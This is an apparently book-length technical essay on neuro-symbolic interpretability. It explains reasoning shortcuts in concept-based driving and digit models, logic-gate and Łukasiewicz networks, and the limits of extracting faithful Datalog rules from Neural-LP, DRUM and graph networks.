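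Marconato and colleagues list many experiments in which hybrids trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, in tasks ranging from arithmetic to driving. For example, a hybrid can confuse pedestrians with red lights on the dashcam images of the BDD-OIA benchmark. A hybrid can even satisfy its rule every time without ever recognising the right digit, as the digit classifier did.

The benchmark library rsbench, released in 2024, contains tasks for studying this gap. One of its measures, *concept collapse*, is the share of possible concept states that the network never uses. The network that reports only "neither" and "red light only" uses two of the four states, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that consistently swapped red lights and pedestrians would use all four states and score zero, even though it would mislabel every scene containing only one of them.

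The library also has a tool, *countrss*, that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. It writes the conditions on a relabelling as a logical formula and uses a solver to estimate how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

Engineers need concept labels to measure concept accuracy or collapse. Without labels, they can train several networks and compare their concepts. If networks that are accurate on the task identify different things as pedestrians, at least one has learned a shortcut. If their concepts match, the networks may still all have learned the same shortcut.

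### Which remedies help

The counts for the driving rule show how much each remedy can achieve. They again assume that all four kinds of scene occur and that the network satisfies each added requirement perfectly.

| What training adds to the stop decisions | Relabellings left | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian only" scenes | 9 | 8 |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian only" and "red light only" scenes | 3 | 2 |
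| A requirement to keep all four kinds of scene distinct | 6 | 5 |
| Emergency-vehicle decisions | 4 | 3 |
| Emergency-vehicle decisions and the requirement to keep scenes distinct | 2 | 1 |
| A separate network for each concept, which sees only the light or only the people | 1 | 0 |

*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy and help most when a few distinctions matter far more than others, such as telling a pedestrian from a red light. But a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify the concepts in the rest. In the worst case, people have to label every combination, and the number doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. A version that needs less labelling uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes and classifies new images by their similarity to them. It works if images of the same concept form clear clusters in the network's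 internal representation.

*More tasks* help if they distinguish concepts that the first task treats alike, as in the emergency vehicle example. A poorly chosen task may leave a shortcut in place. Suppose a network learns addition from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. Adding a second task, deciding whether the first digit is greater than the second, does not expose the error, because the misread digits still give the correct answer for both pairs.

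*Reconstruction* requires the network to rebuild its input from the concepts. The network cannot do this well if it maps two kinds of scene to the same state, so reconstruction rules out collapse but not swaps. Reconstruction suits images of single digits, but a street scene contains far more than its concepts describe, and rebuilding a pedestrian would require additional information, such as an outline that separates the person from the background. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar images the same concepts and different images different ones, has a similar effect and is easier to train, but that effect is not guaranteed.

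Processing objects separately works very well in principle. If one network processes only the light and another only the people, a lone red light can trigger a stop only through the first network and a lone pedestrian only through the second, so neither network can substitute for the other. In practice, another component must first find the light and the people in the image, and any errors it makes carry over into the concepts.

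Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies for shortcuts. None of the four that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA prevented every shortcut, though two of them, concept labels and prototypes, did so on the simpler benchmarks for arithmetic and visual logic.

If shortcuts remain, a network can still be uncertain about the concepts they affect, but ordinary hybrids tend to be confident, partly because many treat concepts as independent. For example, the decision labels do not distinguish a lone pedestrian from a lone red light. If a network gives each concept a probability of 0.5 in a scene with a lone pedestrian, it calculates the probability that at least one is present as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The correct answer is to stop with probability 1, so training pushes the network towards a confident guess about the concepts.

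A method called *bears* avoids this by training 5 to 10 concept networks in a way that encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One may classify the pedestrian as a red light and another as a pedestrian. Since both lead to a confident decision to stop, the averaged decision is confident too. Averaging lowers confidence in the concepts on which the networks differ, but not in a concept such as "green light", on which they all agree. A newer method, NeSyDM, achieves a similar effect with a single network that predicts the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Neither method removes a shortcut by itself, but both show engineers which concepts to distrust and which to label first, and in experiments this reduced the number of labels needed.

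### When the decision rule is learned as well

Concept labels do not guarantee a correct rule if the model has to learn the rule too. Marconato and colleagues describe *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which the concepts, the rule or both are wrong but the answers are right. For example, a model might have to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd from training data that contain every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. It could replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second number from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

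Here the concepts "even" and "odd" are perfectly accurate and only the rule is wrong. A person could find this fault by reading the rule, but could not find a misnamed concept that way, because it would look the same as a correctly named one.

### Is the decision explicit if the names are wrong?

The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would drive exactly as before if an engineer renamed its concepts "A" and "B". Its rule, "stop if A or B", is explicit, but the weights determine which scenes count as A or B.

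How much this matters depends on the error. If the network has consistently swapped two concepts, comparing its outputs with a few labelled scenes will reveal the swap, and an engineer can correct the names. The rule then accurately describes how the decision follows from the concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming fails if the network has merged several true concepts into one. If its output is the same for a lone pedestrian and a lone red light, the rule receives identical values for both and cannot distinguish them, whatever the names.

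Leakage, by contrast, can hide the reason for a decision even when the rule's arithmetic is correct. When the car stops for a cyclist because two concepts each have a value of 0.4, the cyclist appears in neither the rule nor the concept names. Steiner's condition is that explicit information needs a structure with one content at a time. The 0.4 would fail this condition because it stands for both "probably no pedestrian" and "cyclist".

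If the concepts in an explicit rule are misnamed, the rule is one explicit step in a largely implicit decision. To claim that more of the decision is explicit, engineers need labelled scenes that separate the concepts, including scenes where the rule gives the same answer whichever concept is present.

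## Networks whose units are logical operations

In a concept bottleneck model, the part that turns concepts into a decision is often a learned network, so anyone who wants to know its rule must extract it. Some researchers avoid this step by building the network from units that act as logical operations. After training, the weights determine which inputs each operation uses and how it combines them.

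Networks of logical operations are hard to train because exact logical operations output only 0 or 1. A small change to the network usually leaves these outputs unchanged, so it doesn't show how to reduce the network's error. Designers therefore train with versions of these operations that also accept values between 0 and 1, and most designers round the result to exact logic afterwards. The rounded network may behave differently from the one they trained.

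### One unit that is exactly "and"

Łukasiewicz logic gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Its version of "x and y" is min(1, max(0, x + y − 1)). A unit with inputs x and y computes this if both weights are 1, the bias is −1 and the activation function clips the total to the range from 0 to 1.

| x | y | x + y − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

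The first two rows agree with ordinary logic. In the third row, two statements that are each more true than false combine into one that is mostly false.

With a bias of 0, the same unit computes "or" as min(1, x + y). For the car's values of 0.7 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", this gives 0.9, whereas DeepProbLog calculates 0.76 for independent events. The unit therefore implements a formula of Łukasiewicz logic exactly, but it does not generally calculate probabilities correctly.

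*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) gives the general pattern. Each input has a weight of 1, −1 if it is negated, or 0 if it is ignored. A unit with p positive weights and n negative ones is an "and" when its bias is 1 − p and an "or" when its bias is n. For example, "red light and not pedestrian" has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. If every unit fits the pattern, one can write the whole network as a logical formula.

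A unit with whole-number weights is not always a single "and" or "or". For example, on yes-or-no inputs, a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and C are true. Leandro's method splits such a unit into two smaller ones and keeps the split that comes closest to the original. Apart from swapping letters, the only candidates here are "(A and B) or C" and "(A or B) and C", and each is wrong for one of the eight possible inputs. Łukasiewicz logic has an exact formula for this unit, but a single split cannot produce it.

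### Getting the weights to whole numbers

Leandro compares three ways to train these networks. The first uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a fast method for small networks, and pushes the weights towards whole numbers near the end of training. The second stores fractional weights but calculates with their rounded values (1 above ⅓, −1 below −⅓, and 0 in between). The third adds a penalty of w²(1 − w²) for each weight w, which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, and a second penalty that pushes weights towards 0. The second and third methods always produced whole-number weights. The first did so in all ten runs on one dataset and in none of the ten on another.

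Leandro also uses *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that does the adding has two weights of 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an "and" and a bias of 0 makes it an "or". With these connections, the first method succeeded in nine of ten runs on heart disease data, up from none. The adding unit can always be read as a logical operation, but the layer that feeds into it may still need an approximate formula.

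The best results come from single runs. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying figures, one run produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was right on 97.2 per cent of test cases, but the average over ten runs was only 71.4 per cent. The printed formula doesn't show which particular shape and colour its yes-or-no inputs stand for. Leandro attributes the formula's remaining errors to wrong labels in the data. But Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, list a score of 100 per cent for an ordinary decision-tree learner on the same problem. That score would be very unlikely if the test labels contained random errors, so the formula probably misses part of the true rule.

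The heart disease result is also uncertain. Leandro presents a formula that uses 5 of 22 inputs and classifies 85 per cent of test patients correctly, but the table of averages lists exactly 60.0 per cent for the same training method, with no variation across ten runs. These figures are hard to reconcile. The averages for the three methods across all six datasets lie between 47 and 71 per cent, which is poor for data of this kind. Nearly all of them are for rounded networks, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost to rounding and how much to the difficulty of training.

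### Logical Neural Networks keep their fractional weights

Ryan Riegel and colleagues at IBM introduced Logical Neural Networks in 2020. These networks share the abbreviation LNN with Łukasiewicz neural networks and also use clipped units. In the original design, each statement has a lower and an upper bound on its truth instead of a single value. If there is no information about a statement, its bounds are 0 and 1.

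Suppose the bounds for "red light" are 0.9 and 1, and there is no information about "pedestrian". With the plain Łukasiewicz "or", the bounds for "red light or pedestrian" are also 0.9 and 1, so the car can stop without waiting for information about pedestrians. The calculation also works in reverse. If "red light or pedestrian" is certainly true and "red light" is certainly false, the lower bound for "pedestrian" rises to 1. If a statement's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the rules and the facts contradict each other.

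Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, use single truth values and let training adjust the operations themselves. Their "x and y" is β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If β and both weights are 1, this is the Łukasiewicz "and". Other values are allowed as long as the unit still behaves recognisably like an "and". The user chooses a level that counts as "high", for example 0.8. The output must then be at least 0.8 when both inputs are, and at most 0.2 when either input is 0.2 or less. The plain Łukasiewicz unit fails this test, because two inputs of 0.8 give 0.6. Many other settings pass it, including these two:

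| β | w₁ | w₂ | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Two units in a Logical Neural Network can both be written as "x and y", agree when the inputs are clearly true or false, and still differ when the inputs are uncertain. These networks never round their weights, so they avoid the accuracy loss that rounding can cause, but the written rule leaves out the numbers that determine the output in uncertain cases.

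To learn a rule, Sen and colleagues start from a template such as "go south if P and Q" and let training choose P and Q from lists of possible statements. They rewrite the constraints on β and the weights so that ordinary training steps cannot violate them. In a grid navigation task, the system learned to go south if the destination lay to the south and no obstacle was immediately south. Only one statement from each list of eight had a non-zero weight, so the rule was easy to read. About 20 training grids were enough to learn almost perfect rules.

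They also tested the method on filling gaps in large collections of facts. One learned rule infers that people speak the language of the country whose nationality they hold. Another infers where a film was released from the place where a member of its crew got married. Both rules are easy to read, so a reader can see that the second is at best a loose correlation. On the largest collection, the method's mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first, ½ if it always comes second) was 0.307, compared with 0.288 for the best competing method. But the method bases each prediction on a weighted mixture of all possible chains of relations, so any single rule explains only part of a prediction.

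### Neural Logic Networks: rounding one weight at a time

In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) treat the magnitude of each weight as a probability. If the weight from "ball" to an "and" unit is 0.8, there is an 80 per cent probability that being a ball is a necessary condition. If the weight is −0.8, there is the same probability that not being a ball is a necessary condition. The unit's output is the product of one factor for each input. For an input with probability c, the factor is 1 − w(1 − c) if the weight w is positive, and 1 − |w|c if it is negative.

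In one of their examples, a unit has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". Rounding turns these into 1, −1 and 0, which is the readable rule "a ball that is not green". The unit's output changes as follows:

| Object | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy white ball | 1.00 | 1 |
| Light white ball | 0.85 | 1 |
| Light green ball | 0.30 | 0 |
| Light white cup | 0.17 | 0 |

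Rounding moves each weight in the sensible direction, but the changes can add up in a network with many units. Perreault and colleagues therefore don't round all the weights at once. Starting with the last layer and the largest weights, they try each weight as 0 and as 1 (or −1 if it is negative) and keep the value that gives the lower error on the training data. Later choices can then make up for earlier ones. They also retrain the remaining numbers and delete any weight whose removal does no harm. The method is slow because each weight requires further passes through the data.

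The network has one layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units, so the finished model is a list of if-then rules. Each rule has a probability that allows for conditions missing from the data. During training, a penalty keeps the rules short, and a new random rule replaces any rule that has stopped contributing.

Perreault and colleagues compare their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which has similar units but sums their outputs in a final layer of ordinary weights. The F1 scores below are percentages.

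| Dataset | F1, Neural Logic Network | Rules | Conditions per rule | F1, RRL | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 3.0 | 100 | 314 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 5.6 | 99.5 | 462 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 2.5 | 98.9 | 35 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2 | 19 | 5.7 | 95.3 | 101 |
| Income (Adult) | 65.4 | 69 | 22.5 | 80.3 | 2,855 |

The eight tic-tac-toe rules are exactly the eight winning lines, which is about the best result rule learning can give. On the income data, the Neural Logic Network is much less accurate and still needs about 1,560 conditions in total, too many for a person to understand. The scores are for finished models, so they include the effects of rounding, the restricted structure, and training that Perreault and colleagues call difficult.

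Some rules that people find simple are awkward to express with "and" and "or", such as the rule that a balance tips to the side where weight times distance is greater. To express this rule, a Neural Logic Network would have to list all 625 cases in the dataset, and its F1 score on that dataset was below 58 per cent.

The rules also vary from run to run. Another network with perfect accuracy on tic-tac-toe had learned the rows and columns, but for the two diagonals it had rules of the form "X wins if there is no O on this diagonal". These are equivalent to the true diagonal rules for the finished games in the data, but not for a game in progress.

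Four rules correctly classified all 400 patients in the kidney dataset. One of them is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease", which is false as a general statement. Perreault and colleagues warn that the dataset is small and that the rules are suggestions for further research. A doctor who reads the diabetes rule can see that it is wrong, but would find the same error much harder to detect in a set of ordinary weights.

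### Choosing among 16 gates

A logic gate with two binary inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of their four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include "and", "or", "exactly one" and gates that ignore one or both inputs. Petersen and colleagues introduced the *differentiable logic gate network*, in which each unit takes two outputs from the previous layer, chosen at random and then fixed, and learns which of the 16 gates to apply to them.

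During training, the unit computes a soft version of every gate and takes an average of the results weighted by learned probabilities. Suppose it gives "or" a probability of 0.6 and "exactly one" a probability of 0.4. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.2, the soft gates give 0.76 and 0.62, so the unit outputs 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.62 ≈ 0.70. After training, the unit keeps only the most probable gate, here "or". For two inputs of 1, this changes the output from 0.6 to 1.

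The last layer has a group of units for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with 48,000 gates classified 97.7 per cent of images correctly and one with 384,000 gates 98.5 per cent, about the same as an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters. Rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with 5.12 million gates reached only 62.1 per cent. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a later convolutional version reached 85 per cent with just under 29 million gates.

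Rounding also reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that the loss was about 3 per cent and increased with depth. In a 12-layer network, 49.8 per cent of the gates never settled, with their probabilities still about as spread out as before training. The researchers then added random noise to each gate's scores and used only the top-scoring gate in every forward calculation, so that the network trained in nearly the form in which it would run. This removed 98 per cent of the loss and left no gates unsettled.

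Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that rounding can make a network's output wrong even when every unit strongly favours one gate. For example, suppose the outputs of 100 units are added together and the correct total is 1. If each unit gives "always 0" a probability of 99 per cent and "always 1" a probability of 1 per cent, each outputs 0.01 and the total is correct. Rounding turns all 100 units into "always 0", so the total drops to 0. A rounded network with one unit set to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would give the correct total. With 1,000 units, the same error could occur even if each gave "always 0" a probability of 99.9 per cent.

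This example is artificial, but Gerlach's experiments also suggest that confidence is a poor guide, since how settled a gate was had only a weak relation to how much fixing it changed the error. One CIFAR-10 network reached 64.6 per cent accuracy when its gates were rounded at the end of training, and 66.4 per cent when they were all switched to their rounded form partway through. A more elaborate method, which fixed each gate only when the predicted effect on the error was favourable, did no better, at 66.3 per cent. Gerlach concludes that training with exact gates matters more than the precise schedule.

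### Rules in the activation function

Another way to make a network readable is to let training shape its activation functions. *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, which attracted wide interest from 2024, have a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and their units mostly add the results. A person can plot each curve and try to replace it with a familiar formula, such as x² or sin x. If this works for every curve, the whole network can be written as one formula.

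The fault lamp, which should come on when exactly one of two cameras reports red, shows both the appeal and the risk. The network can add the two camera outputs to get u and then apply a curve that is 0 at u = 0, 1 at u = 1 and 0 again at u = 2. One curve does the work of two ReLU units. But several formulas pass through these three points:

| Formula | u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
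| u(2 − u) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| sin(πu/2) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − \|u − 1\| | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Yes-or-no data cannot determine which formula is right. Continuous data narrow the choice, but only within the range they cover. At x = 0.5, x²/2 and 1 − cos x differ by about 2 per cent, so a slightly imprecise curve could match either formula. At x = 3, their values are 4.5 and 2.0. A close fit therefore justifies using the formula within the training range, but gives much less reason to use it beyond that range.

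*Bern2Edge* reports measurements for a related design that keeps ordinary weights but gives each unit a learned polynomial as its activation function. The simplest way to store such a curve is as a table of values. On one dataset, storing 50 values per unit and drawing straight lines between them changed 0.08 per cent of the network's answers, while using the nearest stored value changed 4.78 per cent.

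To turn the curves into rules, the method divides each curve at its turning points into rising and falling parts, which supply the conditions for the rules. The resulting rules were 1.5 percentage points less accurate. Each condition applies to a weighted sum, which combined between 14 and 54 inputs in the first layer of the networks tested. A condition such as "the weighted sum is in the falling part of the curve" is explicit, but few people could relate it to anything they know.

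### Explicit but unreadable

The same complaint applies much more strongly to large logic gate networks. Reading the 29-million-gate circuit at one gate per second would take about 11 months, and the reader would probably still not understand it.

A gate can also be hard to interpret because of its inputs. In a digit classifier, a first-layer gate may compute "this pixel is bright and that one is dark" for two pixels connected at random. The gate has an exact meaning but does not correspond to a stroke, a loop or anything else a person would name. Later gates combine these conditions, and the classifier decides by counting the outputs of hundreds or thousands of gates. An engineer who replaces one "and" with an "or" can calculate what the circuit will do on any given image, but cannot easily predict from reading the changed rule how the circuit's decisions will change.

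This is not much of an objection to the work of Petersen and colleagues, who designed the networks for speed. Their smaller circuits classify over a million digits per second on a single processor core. Other researchers do promise readability, mainly for tabular data whose columns already have names. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) also let training choose the connections between gates. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary networks on 20 classification tasks, with up to a thousand times fewer gate-level operations. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) argues that the logical structure lets people extract readable rules. But if someone still has to extract the rules, the trained network is not its own explanation. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable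 Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) makes a similar case for circuits that replace an already trained network.

Perreault and colleagues answer both parts of the objection most directly. They say that "and" and "or" units are interpretable only if their inputs are, and that deeper layers are harder to interpret because their definitions are increasingly indirect. They therefore stop at two layers and use inputs such as "has diabetes". This answer is convincing for medical records, but images would still need another component to supply named inputs.

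Software can analyze a circuit even if people can't read it. A satisfiability solver can work directly on exact gates, without the arithmetic of ordinary weights, and may be able to prove that a particular failure never occurs. But gates can encode any logical formula, so the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues for ordinary networks also apply to these circuits.

For images, the obvious compromise is to have an ordinary network predict named concepts and apply logical units to those predictions. This brings back concept leakage. Even exact logical units cannot prevent it, because the information beyond the named concepts is already in their inputs.

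## Rule generators and attention weights as explanations

In a network built from logical operations, the rule a person reads is also the rule the system runs. Many hybrids instead reach their answers by ordinary arithmetic, and a separate procedure turns some of the model's numbers into rules or highlights the words that received the most weight. Zhang and Sheng found both kinds of output among the systems they ranked lowest for explainability. Researchers have since compared such rules with the arithmetic behind them and, for several kinds of model, proved where the two differ.

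### Predicting missing facts with rules

A *knowledge graph* is a collection of facts, each of which links two things by a named relation, such as "Anna is a child of Maria" or "Maria is a parent of Ben". Large knowledge graphs are rarely complete, so a common task is to predict the missing facts. One rule for doing so is "if X is a child of Z, and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a sibling of Y". From the two facts above, it derives that Anna is a sibling of Ben. (Taken literally, it also makes everyone their own sibling, so assume that X and Y are different people.)

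This is a rule in *Datalog*, a logical language for databases. In its basic form, a Datalog rule applies if at least one way of filling in its variables satisfies its conditions, and further ways make no difference. The conditions can require facts to be present but cannot require them to be absent, so adding facts never cancels a conclusion. The sibling rule is also a *chain rule*, because its conditions form a path from X through Z to Y.

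The rule doesn't refer to any particular person, so it works equally well for families that were not in the training data. A model that learns a list of numbers for each person needs retraining before it can handle new people.

### From attention weights to rules

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns chain rules by the same gradual adjustments that train other networks. It stores each relation as a table with a row and a column for every person, marking 1 where the relation holds and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table for "child of" by the table for "parent of" gives the number of chains that connect each pair of people. The number for Anna and Ben is 2 if they share both parents and 1 if they are half-siblings.

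Neural-LP mixes all the relations at each step, just as the differentiable logic gates mix all 16 operations during training. It uses *attention weights* that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A recurrent network produces these weights for each relation the system has to predict. A second set of attention weights determines how much each step builds on the results of earlier ones, which allows chains of different lengths. To score a possible answer, the system multiplies each chain's weight by the number of ways the chain matches, then adds up the results.

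To recover rules, an algorithm repeats the same steps and tracks the weights. It starts with an empty chain that has a confidence of 1. Each step extends every chain by every relation and multiplies the chain's confidence by that relation's weight. Ignoring the second set of weights, suppose that for "sibling" the first step gives "child of" a weight of 0.8 and "married to" 0.2, and the second step gives "parent of" 0.5, "married to" 0.3 and "child of" 0.2. The sibling rule, "child of, parent of", then has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chain "married to, child of" has 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The algorithm lists the chains whose confidence is above some threshold.

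The model never uses this list to make predictions. Yang and colleagues leave the weights unrounded because they regard them as degrees of confidence in many rules at once. This works well. On a graph of biomedical facts, Neural-LP placed the right answer among its first ten suggestions 92 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for an earlier rule learner.

### Wrong rules that share parts with right ones

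Giving each step its own weights keeps the number of weights small, but it also means that different rules share weights. An uncle can be the brother of a parent or the husband of an aunt. To learn both rules, the model must put weight on "brother of" and "husband of" in the first step, and on "parent of" and "aunt of" in the second. If all four weights are 0.5, each correct chain gets a confidence of 0.25, but so does "husband of a parent", which would wrongly label fathers as uncles.

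Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The two correct chains use the same four weights as the two mixed ones, "husband of a parent" and "brother of an aunt", so the confidences of each pair have the same product. One of the mixed chains must therefore have at least as much confidence as the weaker correct one. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *DRUM*. If two correct rules of length three have no relation in common, learning them also produces at least two incorrect rules. Neural-LP has this limitation for rules of the maximum length.

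DRUM adds up the results of several sets of step weights, so that one set can represent "brother of a parent" and another "husband of an aunt". With enough sets, DRUM can represent any list of rules and their confidences without adding unwanted rules, but training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

### One shared parent or two

A list of sensible rules can still misdescribe the model. Suppose Neural-LP predicts a fact when its score is above 0.5, and the rule that people who share a parent are siblings has a confidence of 0.4. Full siblings share two parents, so the rule matches twice and they score 0.8. Half-siblings share one parent and score 0.4, so the model does not predict that they are siblings, even though they satisfy the rule.

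If the algorithm lists every rule with a confidence above 0.3, the list is unsound because it includes the sibling rule, which also applies to half-siblings. If the algorithm uses 0.5, the same threshold as the model, the list is incomplete because it omits the sibling rule and so doesn't account for the model's prediction about full siblings.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik proved in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) that for some Neural-LP models no Datalog program is both sound and complete. Their argument also applies to the sibling example. Suppose a program that doesn't mention Paul by name derives that Anna and Ben are siblings from facts about their two shared parents, Maria and Paul. If Paul's name is replaced with Maria's in every fact, every rule that applied before still applies, because basic Datalog cannot check whether two names differ. The program therefore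 still derives that Anna and Ben are siblings, but the model no longer predicts it because they now share only one parent.

The extracted rules are always sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the model's own. Tena Cucala and colleagues used equal thresholds to measure how incomplete the rules were on 12 benchmarks from three knowledge graphs. The rules often reproduced less than 3 per cent of the model's predictions on benchmarks from NELL and Freebase, a collection of general facts, and typically 5 to 30 per cent on those from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A rule's confidence in these models is the product of seven weights. If each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008, so even a threshold of 0.01 excludes most rules. Most predictions must therefore come from the sum of several weak contributions, which a list of separate rules leaves out. People usually judged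 such lists by reading them, so they could not notice the omission.

Replacing every sum in the model with a maximum fixes this problem. The score then depends only on the best single match, so a second shared parent does not raise it. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the original extraction algorithm gives sound and complete rules for this version, as long as both thresholds are the same. But the model can no longer tell full siblings from half-siblings.

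The repaired model was more accurate than the original on nine of the 12 benchmarks and less accurate on the other three. The changes ranged from a gain of 14 percentage points on one NELL benchmark to a loss of 29 on one from WordNet. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the two models as performing about equally well. That is a fair summary for Freebase and NELL, but the WordNet results are little help in comparing the models, because both did worse than guessing on all four WordNet benchmarks. The tests had as many false facts as true ones, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

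### Rules that can count

Another option is to keep the model and use a richer rule language. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) did this for DRUM in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*. DRUM also counts matches, and the ordinary rules extracted from it reproduced less than 7 per cent of its predictions. They added conditions requiring two variables to stand for different things. The rule for full siblings becomes "if X is a child of Z1 and of Z2, both are parents of Y, and Z1 and Z2 are different people, then X is a sibling of Y".

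The algorithm checks the possible combinations of chains and match counts and keeps each one that takes the score over the threshold. It only has to count matches up to a limit, because once a chain has matched often enough to pass the threshold by itself, further matches make no difference. The result is sound and complete for any DRUM model, but the number of combinations grows so fast that the algorithm is hard to use in practice.

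Wang and colleagues offer two ways around this. If the knowledge graph rarely changes, a second algorithm extracts only the rules that explain the model's predictions on that graph. These rules are sound for every graph and reproduce all of the model's predictions on this one. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark, but the rules can have many conditions, which makes them hard to read.

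The other way is to simplify the model. MMDRUM uses a maximum in place of every sum, so its rules are simple chains. SMDRUM still adds the results of the different sets of weights, so it can combine chains but not count matches. The table gives their accuracy on four of the 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 90.2% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| NELL, version 4 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
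| NELL, version 1 | 87.0% | 84.0% | 59.5% |
| WordNet, version 3 | 63.8% | 50.0% | 39.5% |

On the family data, the simplest model was the most accurate and gave rules such as "a daughter of Y's brother is Y's niece". On the last two benchmarks, the same simplification lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An engineer would have to train both versions to find out which case applies.

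Mixing relations is a source of error, as well as counting. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) designed GLIDR, a newer rule learner, for rules with branches and loops. It limits counting but still mixes relations while it learns. When they replaced the mixtures with definite rules, the share of questions for which it ranked the right answer first fell from 93.2 to 68.4 per cent on family relations and from 87.8 to 71.2 per cent on biomedical facts.

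One extracted rule illustrates what goes wrong. It makes X a niece of Y if Y is X's aunt or uncle, X is the niece of some third person, and Y is that person's brother. The last condition requires Y to be a man, so the rule misses every aunt, even though its first condition allows aunts. Johnson and colleagues think searching for the best rules would lose less than their quick method of reading them off the weights.

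### Accurate graph networks with no sound rule

Neural-LP and DRUM at least compute with chains, whereas a *relational graph convolutional network* (R-GCN), a common type of graph neural network, has no such structure. In every layer, it combines each node's numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, using separate weights for each relation, and then applies ReLU. A threshold on the final numbers determines which facts it predicts.

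In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested these networks (R-GCNs) on graphs with planted rules. They chose simple rules, such as "if relation R holds between X and Y, then so does relation S", and added the facts that followed to an existing knowledge graph. One of these graphs, WN-superhier, was based on WordNet and contained so many consequences of the planted rules that the rules should have been as easy as possible to learn. The R-GCN was 99.66 per cent accurate on it, but the researchers proved that no Datalog rule was sound for the trained network. When they trained a version with every negative weight reset to zero after each training step, it was 99.67 per cent accurate and 98 per cent of the planted rules were sound for it.

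Negative weights cause the difference because they allow new facts to lower a score. Suppose a network scores "X is a sibling of Y" as 2 if they share a parent, minus 0.1 for each of X's colleagues, and predicts the fact if the score is at least 1. If X and Y share a parent and X has no colleagues, the network correctly predicts that they are siblings. If X has 11 colleagues, the score is 0.9 and the network no longer predicts the fact, but the rule "people who share a parent are siblings" still derives it. Adding conditions to the rule doesn't help, because Datalog conditions only require facts to be present. A graph that satisfies them will still satisfy them after enough colleagues are added to bring the score below 1. Even a tiny negative weight has this effect, because the sum over neighbours has no limit.

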